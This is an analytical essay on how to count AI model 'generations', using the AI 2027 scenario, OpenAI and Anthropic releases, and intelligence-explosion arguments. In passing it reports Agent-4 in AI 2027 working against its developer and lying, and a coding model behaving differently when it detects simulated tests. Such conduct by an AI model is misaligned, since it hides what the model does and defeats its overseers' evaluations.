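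Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work on longer tasks, with users returning only every few hours or less often. Feedback would then be rarer but more informative, since users would be judging finished work. If Cursor updated its model less often as a result, there would be fewer generations in a given period even as the agents became more capable.

A company with more users can also update its model more often. Rewards from real use are noisy, so each update needs a large batch of interactions, and a popular product collects that batch sooner. Two companies with equally good models and methods could have very different generation counts just because one has more users.

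### Better results from unchanged weights

Ability can also rise without any weight update. Results on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games, depend heavily on the harness, or scaffolding, around the model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for the same model in two harnesses. Astra scored 62.7% at its highest reasoning setting with the standard harness, which keeps only the notes that the model chooses to carry forward. With a harness that also preserved its earlier reasoning and condensed long conversations, it scored 98.6% at the same setting and 99.9% at a lower one. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that OpenAI used the 99.9% figure to declare that artificial general intelligence had arrived.

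Raising GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort from low to maximum in the standard harness also increased its score, from 17.5% to 62.7%. None of these differences involves a new generation by the weight-update criterion. GPT-6.2 Astra, a later release, scored 100% with the more helpful harness (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). GPT-6 Astra's best result was already 99.9%, so 0.1 points was the largest improvement the test could show.

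One could object that the harness revealed an ability the model already had. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) makes a similar case about GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The standard harness had discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped old moves once the record grew too long. OpenAI's own products already used the better settings, so their users gained nothing new.

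The objection is fair, but it weakens the argument from testing. If the same weights can score 13% or 38%, a safety test in one harness may badly underestimate what the model can do in another. A test can become invalid even if the weights stay fixed, so a rule that required new tests only after weight updates would miss some important changes.

Memory can improve an agent in a similar way. *Learning on the Job* (2026) tested agents that learn from feedback while their weights stay frozen. On some tasks an agent went from zero successes in four attempts to three in four, but on many others it still failed every time. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) explains that the improvement from feedback in a conversation disappears once the feedback is no longer there. To keep the improvement, a developer has to store the feedback for later use or train the lesson into the weights.

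*AI 2027* combines the two kinds of improvement. In one of the breakthroughs behind Agent-3, the company first gives a model much more time, more tools or help from other copies, which improves its work without changing its weights. The company then trains the model to reach those results quickly and with less compute. Under the weight-update criterion, only the second stage counts as a new generation, even though the company could have used the better work from the first. Forethought's model without retraining assumes that gains from prompts and tools take effect at once. If all the gains were of this kind, a whole software intelligence explosion could happen without a new generation.

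### Counting only measurable changes in behaviour

An obvious fix is to count an update as a generation only if it changes the model's behaviour by more than some threshold. This excludes trivial updates, but the number of generations then depends on what a developer compares and how precisely it can measure the difference.

As with jumps in effective compute, the developer has to compare each checkpoint with the one that began the current generation, or it will miss gradual change. Suppose the threshold is a change of 2 percentage points in the share of tasks in which a coding model makes edits, and each update lowers that share by 0.2 points. No single update crosses the threshold, but 100 updates, which take about three weeks at Composer's pace, lower the share from 60% to 40%. If the developer compares each checkpoint with the start of the current generation, every tenth update begins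 a new one.

Detecting small changes in behaviour requires large samples. If a model makes edits in about half its tasks, testing two checkpoints on 1,000 tasks each leaves a margin of error of about 4.4 percentage points on the difference between them. Reducing the margin to one point takes about 19,000 tasks each. Rare behaviour is even harder to measure. To be 95% confident that a model does something dangerous in fewer than one conversation in 10,000, a developer needs about 30,000 test conversations without an incident. Frequent testing also produces false alarms. With a new checkpoint every five hours and a 5% chance of a false alarm on each test, a developer would detect about 88 changes a year in a model whose behaviour never changed.

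Test conditions matter as much as sample size. Federico Cassano, the research lead for Composer 2, says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the model can sometimes tell when it is in a simulated environment and then behaves differently. Measurements from real use avoid that problem, but they come too late for a company that wants to check new weights before relying on them. Thorough checks may also be too slow, since Composer could go through 67 checkpoints during a two-week safety review.

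The developer must also decide which behaviours to measure and how to combine them. A safety team would want to count any large change, including Composer's growing reluctance to edit code. A takeoff forecaster would count only improvements, mainly those that help with AI research, which makes the definition similar to one based on equal steps on a capability scale. Applying the threshold to the whole system would also count changes in tools, memory and reasoning time, but a new generation could then begin without a weight update.

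## One scenario counted four ways

Counting the same events under different definitions is the easiest way to see what effect the definition has. *AI 2027* suits this comparison because it follows OpenBrain almost month by month. Its dates are guesses, and its writers think the progress they describe for 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times slower or faster.

### The named agents

OpenBrain numbers its main models:

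- Agent-1 finishes its main training in late 2025. OpenBrain's new datacenters can deliver 10^28 FLOP in 150 days, and a chart in *AI 2027* puts Agent-1 itself at 4 × 10^27 FLOP, or 200 times as much as GPT-4.
- Agent-2 is already in post-training in January 2027. OpenBrain updates its weights every day, and it triples the speed of algorithmic progress.
- Agent-3 follows in March, with a progress multiplier of 4. It can reason in long lists of numbers instead of words, and OpenBrain has a better way to train it on the results of slow, careful work.
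- Agent-4 appears in September, with a multiplier of 50. It needs about 4,000 times as much computation as a human brain to learn the same skills, which is far less than earlier models needed.
- Agent-5 appears in November, but only in one of the story's two endings.

The endings split in October, when OpenBrain's researchers have evidence that Agent-4 is working against the company. In the race ending, a committee of executives and officials votes 6–4 to keep using it. Agent-4 then designs Agent-5, which OpenBrain deploys internally.

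In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and trains Safer-1, a weaker model whose reasoning people can read. *AI 2027* estimates that Agent-4 could by then make AI research 70 times as fast, and Safer-1 only 20 times. Safer-2, Safer-3 and Safer-4 follow in January, February and April 2028, and there is no Agent-5.

The model names in *AI 2027* follow no single criterion. Agent-1 stands out for the scale of its training, Agent-2 for learning continuously, Agent-3 for its new algorithms, Agent-4 for learning efficiently and Agent-5 for an architecture that is arguably a new paradigm. Raw training compute doesn't explain the names either. Agent-1 used four times as much as Agent-0. In an online discussion of the scenario, a member of its team puts an early version of Agent-2 at 10^28 FLOP, only 2.5 times as much as Agent-1. By the scenario's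 figures, GPT-4 used 67 times as much as GPT-3.

A new name is also a poor guide to how much has changed. When Agent-3 replaces Agent-2, the multiplier rises from 3 to 4. It then reaches 25 by August, before OpenBrain names another model. Each of the two endings adds one name between October and December, but Agent-5 is a huge advance and Safer-1 is a step back.

Counting only public releases gives a different sequence. OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 and Agent-3 to itself, and in July 2027 it releases Agent-3-mini, a distilled model that is less capable than Agent-3 but ten times cheaper. In the race ending, this is OpenBrain's only public release that year, since Agent-5 doesn't reach the general public until 2028.

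### Fresh pretraining runs

Agent-2 counts as a new generation, dated to January 2027 because OpenBrain puts the model to use that month. OpenBrain is also post-training it in January, so pretraining must have finished earlier, which fits the early version's date of late 2026.

Agent-3 is harder to classify. It is probably not a new generation, though nothing in the scenario settles the matter. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain goes back to Agent-2's pretraining to build Safer-1, which suggests that Agent-3 may have had a different base. But the timing makes a new base unlikely. Copies of Agent-2 help make the breakthroughs behind Agent-3, which is ready by March, so there is no time for anything close to a 150-day run. AI 2027 also expects reasoning without words to become worthwhile partly because post-training will be a larger share of all training, so OpenBrain could have added this kind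 of reasoning to an existing base.

There are two accounts of Agent-4. An appendix to *AI 2027* describes it as beginning "life as a copy of Agent-3". The two models share a pretraining setup, but Agent-4 has had much more and better post-training, so on this account it is clearly not a new generation.

According to a footnote to the September chapter, however, OpenBrain tests Agent-4's architecture at smaller scales and then scales it up, and training takes around three weeks on a large part of its cluster. A copy of a trained network normally keeps that network's architecture, so the two accounts are hard to reconcile. The three weeks might cover only post-training. If they cover a new pretraining run, Agent-4 begins a new generation eight months after Agent-2, and OpenBrain has cut the length of a run to about a seventh of the earlier 150 days.

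The first account is more detailed and more consistent with OpenBrain's decision in June to start no new giant training runs, so this count excludes Agent-4.

Agent-5 doesn't count as a new generation either, even though it is the most radical redesign in the story, because it starts from Agent-4's weights. Agent-4 creates it by learning how its own network works and rewriting much of that network as readable code.

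That leaves one generation in 2027, or two if Agent-3 had a new base. OpenBrain's Chinese rival, DeepCent, also gains one through theft. Chinese spies steal Agent-2's weights in February, and the active part of the theft takes less than two hours. Once DeepCent deploys the stolen model, it has a new best system with a freshly pretrained base. A company that can steal a model can therefore gain a generation in less time than a training run takes.

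### Capability tiers

In the race ending, AI reaches the four tiers of the original takeoff forecast in March, August, November and December. The intervals are five, three and one months.

The tiers match the names only loosely. Agent-2 doesn't reach any tier, Agent-3 is the superhuman coder, and Agent-5 passes the last two tiers within about a month. The superhuman AI researcher has two possible dates, because a milestone table in *AI 2027* puts it in August, while the chapter that gives Agent-4 this title is set in September. The intervals between tiers shrink with either date, and with the later one they are six, two and one months.

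The gaps shrink more steadily in the story than in the forecast behind it. Kokotajlo and Lifland's median estimates for the same three gaps are about four, four and two months.

The slowdown ending has only two new tiers in 2027, since the two endings diverge after the second. Safer-3, in February 2028, is better than top human experts at nearly every cognitive task and has a multiplier of 200, slightly below the 250 that Kokotajlo and Lifland expect from a superintelligent AI researcher. If Safer-3 still qualifies for that tier, and Safer-4 is the artificial superintelligence that appears in April, the intervals between tiers are five, six and two months. The committee's vote lengthens the second interval and delays the last tier by four months, so the intervals shorten steadily only in the race ending.

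### Weight updates

The scenario explicitly describes daily updates only for Agent-2. But from June, OpenBrain trains its existing model almost continuously, and Agent-4's training is also continuous, so roughly one generation a day is a fair estimate for the whole year, or 365 generations if the updates never pause.

Most of them are too small to matter individually, but the slowdown ending shows why someone might keep track of them. OpenBrain's alignment researchers take frozen versions of Agent-4 from one week ago, two weeks ago and so on, isolate them from one another, and ask each the same questions about its past research. The versions' lies contradict one another, which helps expose what Agent-4 has been hiding.

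With a multiplier of 50, OpenBrain makes about a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. Two frozen versions of Agent-4 made a week apart could therefore differ as much as two models made a year apart at the old pace.

### Effective compute

*AI 2027* gives no running total for effective compute. The estimate below is a reconstruction from the multipliers in the story, and nobody on the *AI 2027* team has endorsed it.

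As in the earlier calculations, effective compute grows by 1 OOM a year without help from AI, half of it from algorithms and half from hardware. With a multiplier of m, the growth rate in OOMs a year is

g = 0.5 + 0.5m

Each multiplier applies until the scenario gives a new one. The estimate also assumes that better algorithms reach OpenBrain's best model immediately, which is more reasonable with daily updates than with long pretraining runs.

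| Period in 2027 | Multiplier | OOMs a year | OOMs gained | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January and February | 3 | 2 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| March to May | 4 | 2.5 | 0.63 | 0.96 |
| June and July | 10 | 5.5 | 0.92 | 1.88 |
| August | 25 | 13 | 1.08 | 2.96 |
| September | 50 | 25.5 | 2.13 | 5.08 |

Effective compute grows by about 5 OOMs in nine months. That is between two and three 100-fold generations, or between eight and nine fourfold ones. The first 100-fold jump takes about seven months, until early August, and the second takes six more weeks. The first fourfold jump takes 100 days, but by September each one takes nine days. About 40% of the OOMs are gained in September.

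The steps in the table are artificial because the multiplier would rise gradually between the dates. If it rises exponentially from each figure to the next, as in the takeoff forecast, and reaches Agent-4's value of 70 at the start of October, the total is 6.8 OOMs.

This smoother version also fits that forecast's estimates of the work involved. In it, OpenBrain does the equivalent of about 4.4 years of unaided human research between March and August. If the multiplier then reaches 250 at the start of November, OpenBrain does the equivalent of another 20 years by then. Kokotajlo and Lifland's median estimates of the research needed to cross those two gaps are 4 and 19 years.

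Diminishing returns lower the estimate, because the formula treats every year of human research as worth half an OOM. Suppose instead that each doubling of accumulated research brings the same gain, much as in Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast. Suppose also that ten years' worth of research has accumulated by January 2027, and that returns are half an OOM a year at that point.

If S is the accumulated research in years, then

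OOMs gained from algorithms = 5 × ln(S ÷ 10)

The multipliers in the table give 9.4 years' worth of research by the end of September, which raises S to 19.4. Algorithms then gain 3.3 OOMs instead of 4.7. Hardware adds about 0.4, for a total of 3.7 OOMs, which is enough for one 100-fold generation or six fourfold ones.

The two corrections largely cancel, so applying both gives 4.5 OOMs, close to the simple estimate of 5. That estimate is therefore reasonable up to September, with a range from about 3.7 to 6.8.

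The simple method fails after that. The assumption about diminishing returns hardly matters in the summer, but it largely determines the result by December. Suppose OpenBrain's multiplier is 70 in October, then rises to the last two tiers' values, 250 in November and 2,000 in December. Algorithms would gain about 100 OOMs by the end of the year without diminishing returns, but about 15 with them.

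Modellers disagree about how much algorithms can improve. In GATE, an economic model from Epoch AI, the default limit on software efficiency is 10,000 times its level in 2025. On the simple estimate, OpenBrain would pass that limit in September, even if it had made no progress before January 2027. Kokotajlo and Lifland consider the figure far too low and point out that the default in Davidson's model is a trillion.

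The limit could also be close. If it came after five to ten years' worth of human research, as in the scenario's plateau example, OpenBrain would reach it between late August and early October. The September chapter says progress will soon meet the limits of "the Agent-4 paradigm". In the race ending, OpenBrain gets past them because Agent-5 is built differently.

A company's computing power can also increase suddenly. In the slowdown ending, the government closes the AI projects of five rival companies and sells most of their computing power to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's AI compute rises from 20% to 50%. If OpenBrain used all of it for training, that would be a gain of 0.4 OOMs, or two thirds of a fourfold generation, without any research.

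### The counts compared

The table covers January to December 2027, except for the two effective compute rows, which stop at the end of September. The brackets give the range from the corrections above.

| Criterion | Count, race ending | Count, slowdown ending | Intervals, race ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh pretraining run | 1, or 2 if Agent-3 had a new base | the same | none, or one of 2 months |
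| 100-fold jump in effective compute | 2 (1 to 3) | the same | 7 months, then 6 weeks |
| Fourfold jump in effective compute | 8 (6 to 11) | the same | from 100 days down to 9 |
| Capability tier | 4 | 2 | 5, 3 and 1 months |
| Any weight update | about 365 | up to 365 | 1 day |
| OpenBrain's own names | 4 | 4 | 2, 6 and 2 months |

The intervals between generations shrink only if generations are counted by effective compute or capability tier. Every jump in effective compute is the same size, so those intervals shrink whenever growth speeds up. The gaps between capability tiers get larger and take more work to cross, so those intervals shrink only because OpenBrain's research speeds up by more than the work increases.

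OpenBrain has chosen to update the model's weights daily, so updates arrive at a constant rate, but each one contains more progress as the year goes on. On the simple estimate, an average update adds 1.3% to effective compute in January and 17% in September.

By the pretraining criterion, the last new generation arrives in January, or in March if Agent-3 counts. At that point the multiplier is 3 or 4, and nearly all of the takeoff is still to come. Someone who measured the pace by pretraining runs would conclude that OpenBrain had stalled.

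Generations measured by effective compute could nearly stop too. If algorithms reached a hard limit in October and OpenBrain's hardware kept growing at its normal rate, the next fourfold increase would take more than 14 months and the next 100-fold increase would take four years.

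## Frontier releases from 2024 to 2026 counted the same ways

Real releases are harder to count than fictional ones, mainly because companies rarely disclose which models share a base. The table covers OpenAI's main line over 30 months. The last column uses several scales, so its values are comparable only between models on the same scale.

| Model | Release | Base model | Training compute | Measured ability |
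|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | New | Undisclosed | — |
| o1 | 5 December 2024 | Undisclosed, probably GPT-4o's | Undisclosed | About 1 standard deviation above o1-preview in programming and mathematics contests |
| GPT-4.5 | 27 February 2025 | New | Roughly 10 times GPT-4 | 2.09 on Ho and colleagues' scale |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | Undisclosed | Under 3 times GPT-4 | Time horizon of about 1.5 hours |
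| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | Probably not new | Less than GPT-4.5 | 2.65 on Ho and colleagues' scale |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | Unclear | Undisclosed | — |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | New, according to press reports | Undisclosed | High cyber rating from OpenAI (Instant version) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | Very probably new | OpenAI's largest run so far | Critical cyber rating; 166 on Epoch AI's index |
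| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November 2026 | Undisclosed, probably GPT-6 Astra's | Undisclosed | 5.2 points above GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work |

### Evidence for new base models

System cards, the test reports companies publish with their models, are little help. OpenAI's card for o3 describes large-scale reinforcement learning but doesn't name the network o3 started from. OpenAI described GPT-5 in much the same general terms.

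EU filings look more promising, because developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training content on a form that asks whether the model is a modification of another. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) says the model is "not a modification or a fine-tune of a prior model". OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) and *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) give the same answer. If these answers are taken literally, there are three new base models, which by coincidence are exactly 133 days apart.

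Read literally, OpenAI's answer contradicts The Next Web's report that GPT-5.5 had the first fully retrained base since GPT-4.5. But the answer and the report can both be true, because the question on the form from the European Commission (2025) covers only modifications of models "already placed on the Union market", and developers don't usually sell the base itself. If OpenAI post-trained GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 separately from one unreleased base, neither is a modification of the other. OpenAI worded its answer more broadly than the question, but may have meant it only in the question's narrower sense. A denial that a model is a modification therefore doesn't establish that it has a new base, although an admission would be strong evidence against one.

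The number of filings is no better as a count of bases. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, several versions can share a summary if its content is the same for each, and a developer that keeps training a model updates the old summary. Many filings are also missing. In its overview *GPAI Training Transparency*, the Dublin research group AIAL reports that it had found 80 summaries but none for another 46 models that it thinks need one. These include GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6.

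The filings also give dates for the training data. OpenAI's web crawl ended in August 2025 for GPT-5.2, December 2025 for GPT-5.5 and May 2026 for GPT-6 Astra. The newer data is equally consistent with a new base model each time and with continued training of an existing one. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 includes data from July 2026, the month of the model's release, which is too late for a full pretraining run. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) shows that OpenAI was already testing Astra by 6 August, the date of the model's latest training data. The latest data must have been added late in training, so its date is weak evidence of when pretraining took place.

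Other evidence for a new base is stronger in Astra's case. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, the model came from the company's largest-ever training run, on more than 100,000 chips in Texas. OpenAI also says in its safety overview that it made Astra better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol partly by improving the composition of the pretraining data. Changing that composition is hard without pretraining on the new mixture. A fresh run is the simpler explanation, though OpenAI could conceivably have trained GPT-5.5's unreleased base much further.

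GPT-6.2 Astra followed 75 days later. TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* (2026), an entry in a software directory, gives the model's knowledge cutoff as 18 May 2026, and OpenAI's crawl for GPT-6 Astra ended in the same month. This suggests that the two models share a base, though a directory is a weak source and two different bases could use data from the same month.

### Compute and the old numbering rule

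Until 2025, OpenAI's whole-number GPT releases roughly followed the effective-compute criterion. Each used about 100 times as much training compute as the one before, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). GPT-5 broke the pattern. Epoch AI judges that its final training run very likely used less compute than GPT-4.5's, although its total compute, including experiments, was probably higher.

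Epoch AI attributes this to post-training having become a much better use of compute. Developers typically spent about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training until the methods behind reasoning models appeared around September 2024. In Epoch AI's illustration, spending $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training now achieves what used to take $200 million and $2 million, a ninefold saving. The saving varies by benchmark, and the estimate rests on limited data.

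OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks this would have taken more time, experiments and data than the company could manage with rivals close behind, so it worked on a smaller model instead.

Epoch AI cites an estimate that post-training compute grows tenfold every four months. At that rate, if it started at 1% of pretraining compute, it would catch up in eight months. By the time of Astra, the "largest-ever training run" could therefore include a great deal of reinforcement learning, and readers can't tell from the phrase alone how large the pretraining part was.

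Epoch AI predicted in 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5, and OpenAI's description of Astra supports this prediction. OpenAI has not published a figure in FLOP. As a rough guide to the scale, 100,000 chips each sustaining 10^15 operations a second for 100 days would perform about 9 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly 40 times as much as GPT-4 used.

Transformer estimates that a GPT-5 on the old trend would need 10^27 FLOP of pretraining compute, so a GPT-6 would need about 10^29. Even a full year on those 100,000 chips would supply only 3 × 10^27. By the old rule, the model that OpenAI calls GPT-6 would be closer to a GPT-5.

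### Where version numbers mislead

GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 show the clearest mismatch. GPT-4.5 had a new, much larger base model but moved up only half a version number. GPT-5 moved up a whole number, probably without a new base model, though it gained more on Ho and colleagues' scale. Epoch AI suspects that GPT-4.5 was an attempt to build GPT-5. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believes OpenAI found the model worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. If so, OpenAI chose the name partly based on performance, and might have called the same model GPT-5 if it had performed better.

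People also disagreed about how big a step GPT-5 was. Wildeford reported in *GPT-5* that early testers agreed the model was an incremental improvement. Epoch AI found dramatic benchmark gains both from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Much of the disagreement probably comes from comparing GPT-5 with different earlier models. Someone using OpenAI's best model in August 2025 was comparing GPT-5 with o3, which was 16 weeks old, while Epoch AI's comparison with GPT-4 covers 29 months. Releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 had already delivered much of the improvement.

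GPT-6 Astra may be a new base model with a modest gain, depending on the test. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called it a "generational leap", according to Axios. Its lead over GPT-5.6 Sol on Epoch AI's index was only about three months of progress. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, OpenAI reports that the score rose from 65.7% to 72.6% and the time per task fell from about 75 minutes to 40. The comparison with Sol probably understates what the new base model contributed, because OpenAI had spent months improving the previous models after pretraining and had only just begun that work on Astra.

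The next release improved Astra without any sign of a new base model. Rojas (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of multi-step professional tasks, at less than a third of the cost. A forecaster who looks only at scores would miss the drop in cost, which is most of the improvement.

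Developers sometimes skip version numbers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) notes that there was never a GPT-5.4 Instant, so the model's predecessor is GPT-5.3 Instant. Subtracting the version numbers gives two steps between these models, although users saw only one.

### Anthropic's line

Anthropic discloses even less about its base models, and its model names correspond less closely to any of the four criteria. None of the models below has a publicly confirmed pretraining run of its own.

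| Model | Release | Measured or stated ability |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | Time horizon of about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | Time horizon of about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | "Striking leap" over Opus 4.6 on many benchmarks |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May 2026 | No advance on Anthropic's most capable model |
| Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | Similar to each other except where Fable's safeguards apply |
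| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July 2026 | Not more capable overall than Fable 5 |

The biggest jump that Anthropic describes came with Mythos Preview, which has no version number. Opus 5 has a new whole number, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) calls it an upgrade to Opus 4.8 and ranks it no higher overall than Fable 5. Anthropic says that Opus 4.8 "builds on Opus 4.7", which sounds like further training of the same network, but companies also use such phrases for a product line.

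AIAL's *Claude Opus 4.5* lists the model as new rather than fine-tuned, but AIAL found no filing for it, so the label is not evidence of a new pretraining run. In the filing for Opus 5, Anthropic answered "Not applicable" to the question about modified models. That answer has the same limits as OpenAI's denials.

Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are the same model, with the same weights, so they count as one generation by every criterion. Anthropic added safeguards to Fable 5, and when these detect a risky prompt, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead, according to iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use*. The name Fable 5 therefore covers two models, though Anthropic expected Opus 4.8 to answer in fewer than 5% of sessions.

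If only models that advanced Anthropic's frontier count, the company released a new generation about every two months after Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6 came 73 days later, Mythos Preview 61 days after that, and Mythos 5 after another 63 days. Nobody outside the company knows how many of the three were trained from scratch.

### Whether the intervals have shortened

For OpenAI, the four criteria give these counts between GPT-4o and GPT-6.2 Astra. Brackets show the range under the alternative assumptions explained below.

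| Criterion | New generations after GPT-4o | Mean interval | Change over the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh pretraining run | 3 (2 to 4) | 281 days (211 to 422) | Latest interval is 133 days |
| 100-fold jump in effective compute | 1.4 (1.2 to 2) | 21 months (15 to 25) | Unknown |
| Fourfold jump in effective compute | 4.7 (4 to 6.6) | 6.4 months (4.5 to 7.5) | Unknown |
| Research tier, such as Automated Coder | 0 | None | None |
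| Named model, as a minimum for weight updates | 12 | 77 days | From 90 days to 67 |

The first row counts GPT-4.5, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, with intervals of 290, 420 and 133 days. GPT-4.5 is doubtful because a new generation must be the company's best system, and GPT-4.5 was slightly behind the older o1-mini on Ho and colleagues' scale. Leaving it out gives intervals of 710 and 133 days. Keeping GPT-4.5 and also counting GPT-5.2 as a new base, which a literal reading of its filing would require, gives intervals of 290, 287, 133 and 133 days.

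The latest interval is much shorter than the first on all three readings. But the evidence for a faster pace is one short interval, or two if GPT-5.2 counts, and the interval before it was the longest on the main reading. We would need to see one or two more new base models to tell whether OpenAI has sped up.

The effective compute figures come from Ho and colleagues' estimate of 2.7 OOMs (2.3 to 3.8) of growth between GPT-4 and GPT-5. The two releases were 2.4 years apart, so effective compute grew by about 1.1 OOMs a year. The table applies this rate to the whole period, so it cannot show whether the intervals changed. The rate since GPT-5 is uncertain because OpenAI has published no compute figures for its later models.

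Spending on compute is a poor substitute. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that it is growing threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic, but companies also use that compute to run experiments and serve customers.

Neither company has a generation to count under the research tiers used in takeoff forecasts. OpenAI's own ratings for cyber capability provide one interval, from High to Critical. In April 2025, o3 was still below High. By May 2026 OpenAI was treating GPT-5.5 Instant as High, and in September Astra became its first model at Critical. The interval was therefore between 4 and 17 months, and there is no earlier one to compare it with.

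The best evidence of acceleration comes from counting generations as equal steps on a capability scale. METR found that Anthropic has gained index points about twice as fast since October 2025, so the time between its generations has about halved, whatever the step size. If each OOM of effective compute adds the same number of points, as the AI Futures Model assumes, the time Anthropic takes to gain each OOM has also about halved.

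The pace of named model releases changed much less. The last row of the table adds o1-preview, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol to the releases listed at the start. OpenAI released a model every 90 days on average up to GPT-5 and every 67 days afterwards. That difference depends heavily on which models are counted. Adding GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released to developers in April 2025, lowers the first figure to 75 days.

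The true number of weight updates is certainly higher. Outside testers received several checkpoints of o3 before its release, and OpenAI warns in its system card that scores for o1 may differ from those at launch because they come from the latest version of the live model. Those versions had no new names that outsiders could use to count them.

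## Chains of successors: shrinking intervals and accumulating errors

In an older usage, a generation is one step in a chain of machines, each of which builds the next. Real releases are hard to count this way because outsiders can't tell how much each model contributed to its successor. But two common arguments about takeoff use this definition. In one, the intervals between generations shrink until progress explodes. In the other, each machine makes small errors in passing its values to the next, and the errors accumulate.

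### Good's and Chalmers's arguments

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of these activities, so such a machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that there would be an "intelligence explosion", and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

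This argument starts from a capability tier and needs no unit after that, since "better" can mean any improvement. It also contains no timetable, though the popular summary quoted in Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* adds one, in which more intelligent generations appear "more and more rapidly". Even with a timetable, the machines could keep improving forever without getting much better, because the argument sets no minimum size for each improvement.

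The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gave a more exact version. "AI" here means a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" means one more intelligent than any human. "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument has three premises, which hold unless something like a disaster, a ban or a lack of interest intervenes:

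1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

The first premise only requires AI to reach a threshold. One reason to believe it is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people should be able to do the same faster. The second requires a method that developers can extend, such as a learning algorithm they can improve. Either a single new base model or a hundred small updates could take them past the next threshold, so neither premise depends on what counts as a generation.

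Chalmers's third premise does need a definition of a generation. He calls the first AI+ system AI₁, its human or artificial creator AI₀, and the difference in intelligence between them δ. Each system then creates a successor that is more intelligent than itself by at least δ, and enough of these steps lead to AI++. A system therefore counts as a new generation if its predecessor built it and it is more intelligent than that predecessor by at least δ. The second condition makes this definition closest to counting equal steps on a capability scale.

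The size of δ hardly matters to the conclusion. If δ is a ratio, and AI++ requires 100 times the starting intelligence, then

generations needed = ln 100 ÷ ln δ

A hundredfold increase in intelligence takes 49 generations if each improves on the last by 10%, or seven if each doubles it. Either chain reaches that level as long as the steps don't shrink. Chalmers calls this assumption the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

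Suppose the thesis fails, and successive gains are 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on. They compound to a total gain of only 21%, however long the chain continues. No explosion occurs, whether we count every successor, which gives infinitely many generations, or require a gain of 10%, which gives two.

Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle, but finds the thesis plausible, partly because small differences in ability between human designers seem to produce large differences in what they design. The philosopher David Thorstad is less convinced. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper cites evidence that exponential improvements in hardware have brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction. The number of transistors in the best circuits grew by a factor of about 33 million between 1972 and 2022, but computers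 clearly didn't become 33 million times more intelligent.

That is evidence only about gains from hardware, and a better designer could improve other things too. The size of the gains also depends on the scale used to measure them. Chess ability, for example, is usually measured in Elo points, and a 400-point gain multiplies a player's expected odds of winning by ten, so a linear gain in points is an exponential gain in odds. Chalmers concedes that if the argument works on one measure of intelligence, it almost certainly fails on some rescaled measure, such as a logarithmic one. The measure has to match what people ordinarily mean by intelligence, which leaves much room for disagreement about δ.

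### Intervals that shrink

None of this makes the intervals shorter. Chalmers treats a "speed explosion" as logically independent of an intelligence explosion, and traces the idea to *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. At the time, the cost of computing was halving about every four years. Solomonoff assumed that the rate of improvement was proportional to the number of computer scientists, so once there were as many artificial scientists as human ones, the halving time would fall to two years. Cheaper computing would then allow more artificial scientists, who would make computing cheaper still.

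The equations contain no generations. Let c be the size of the whole research community, human and artificial, and x the computing power that a dollar buys, both set to 1 at the start. R is yearly spending, as a fraction of what it would cost at the start to match the human community. Then

yearly growth of c = R × x

yearly growth of ln x = 0.173 × c

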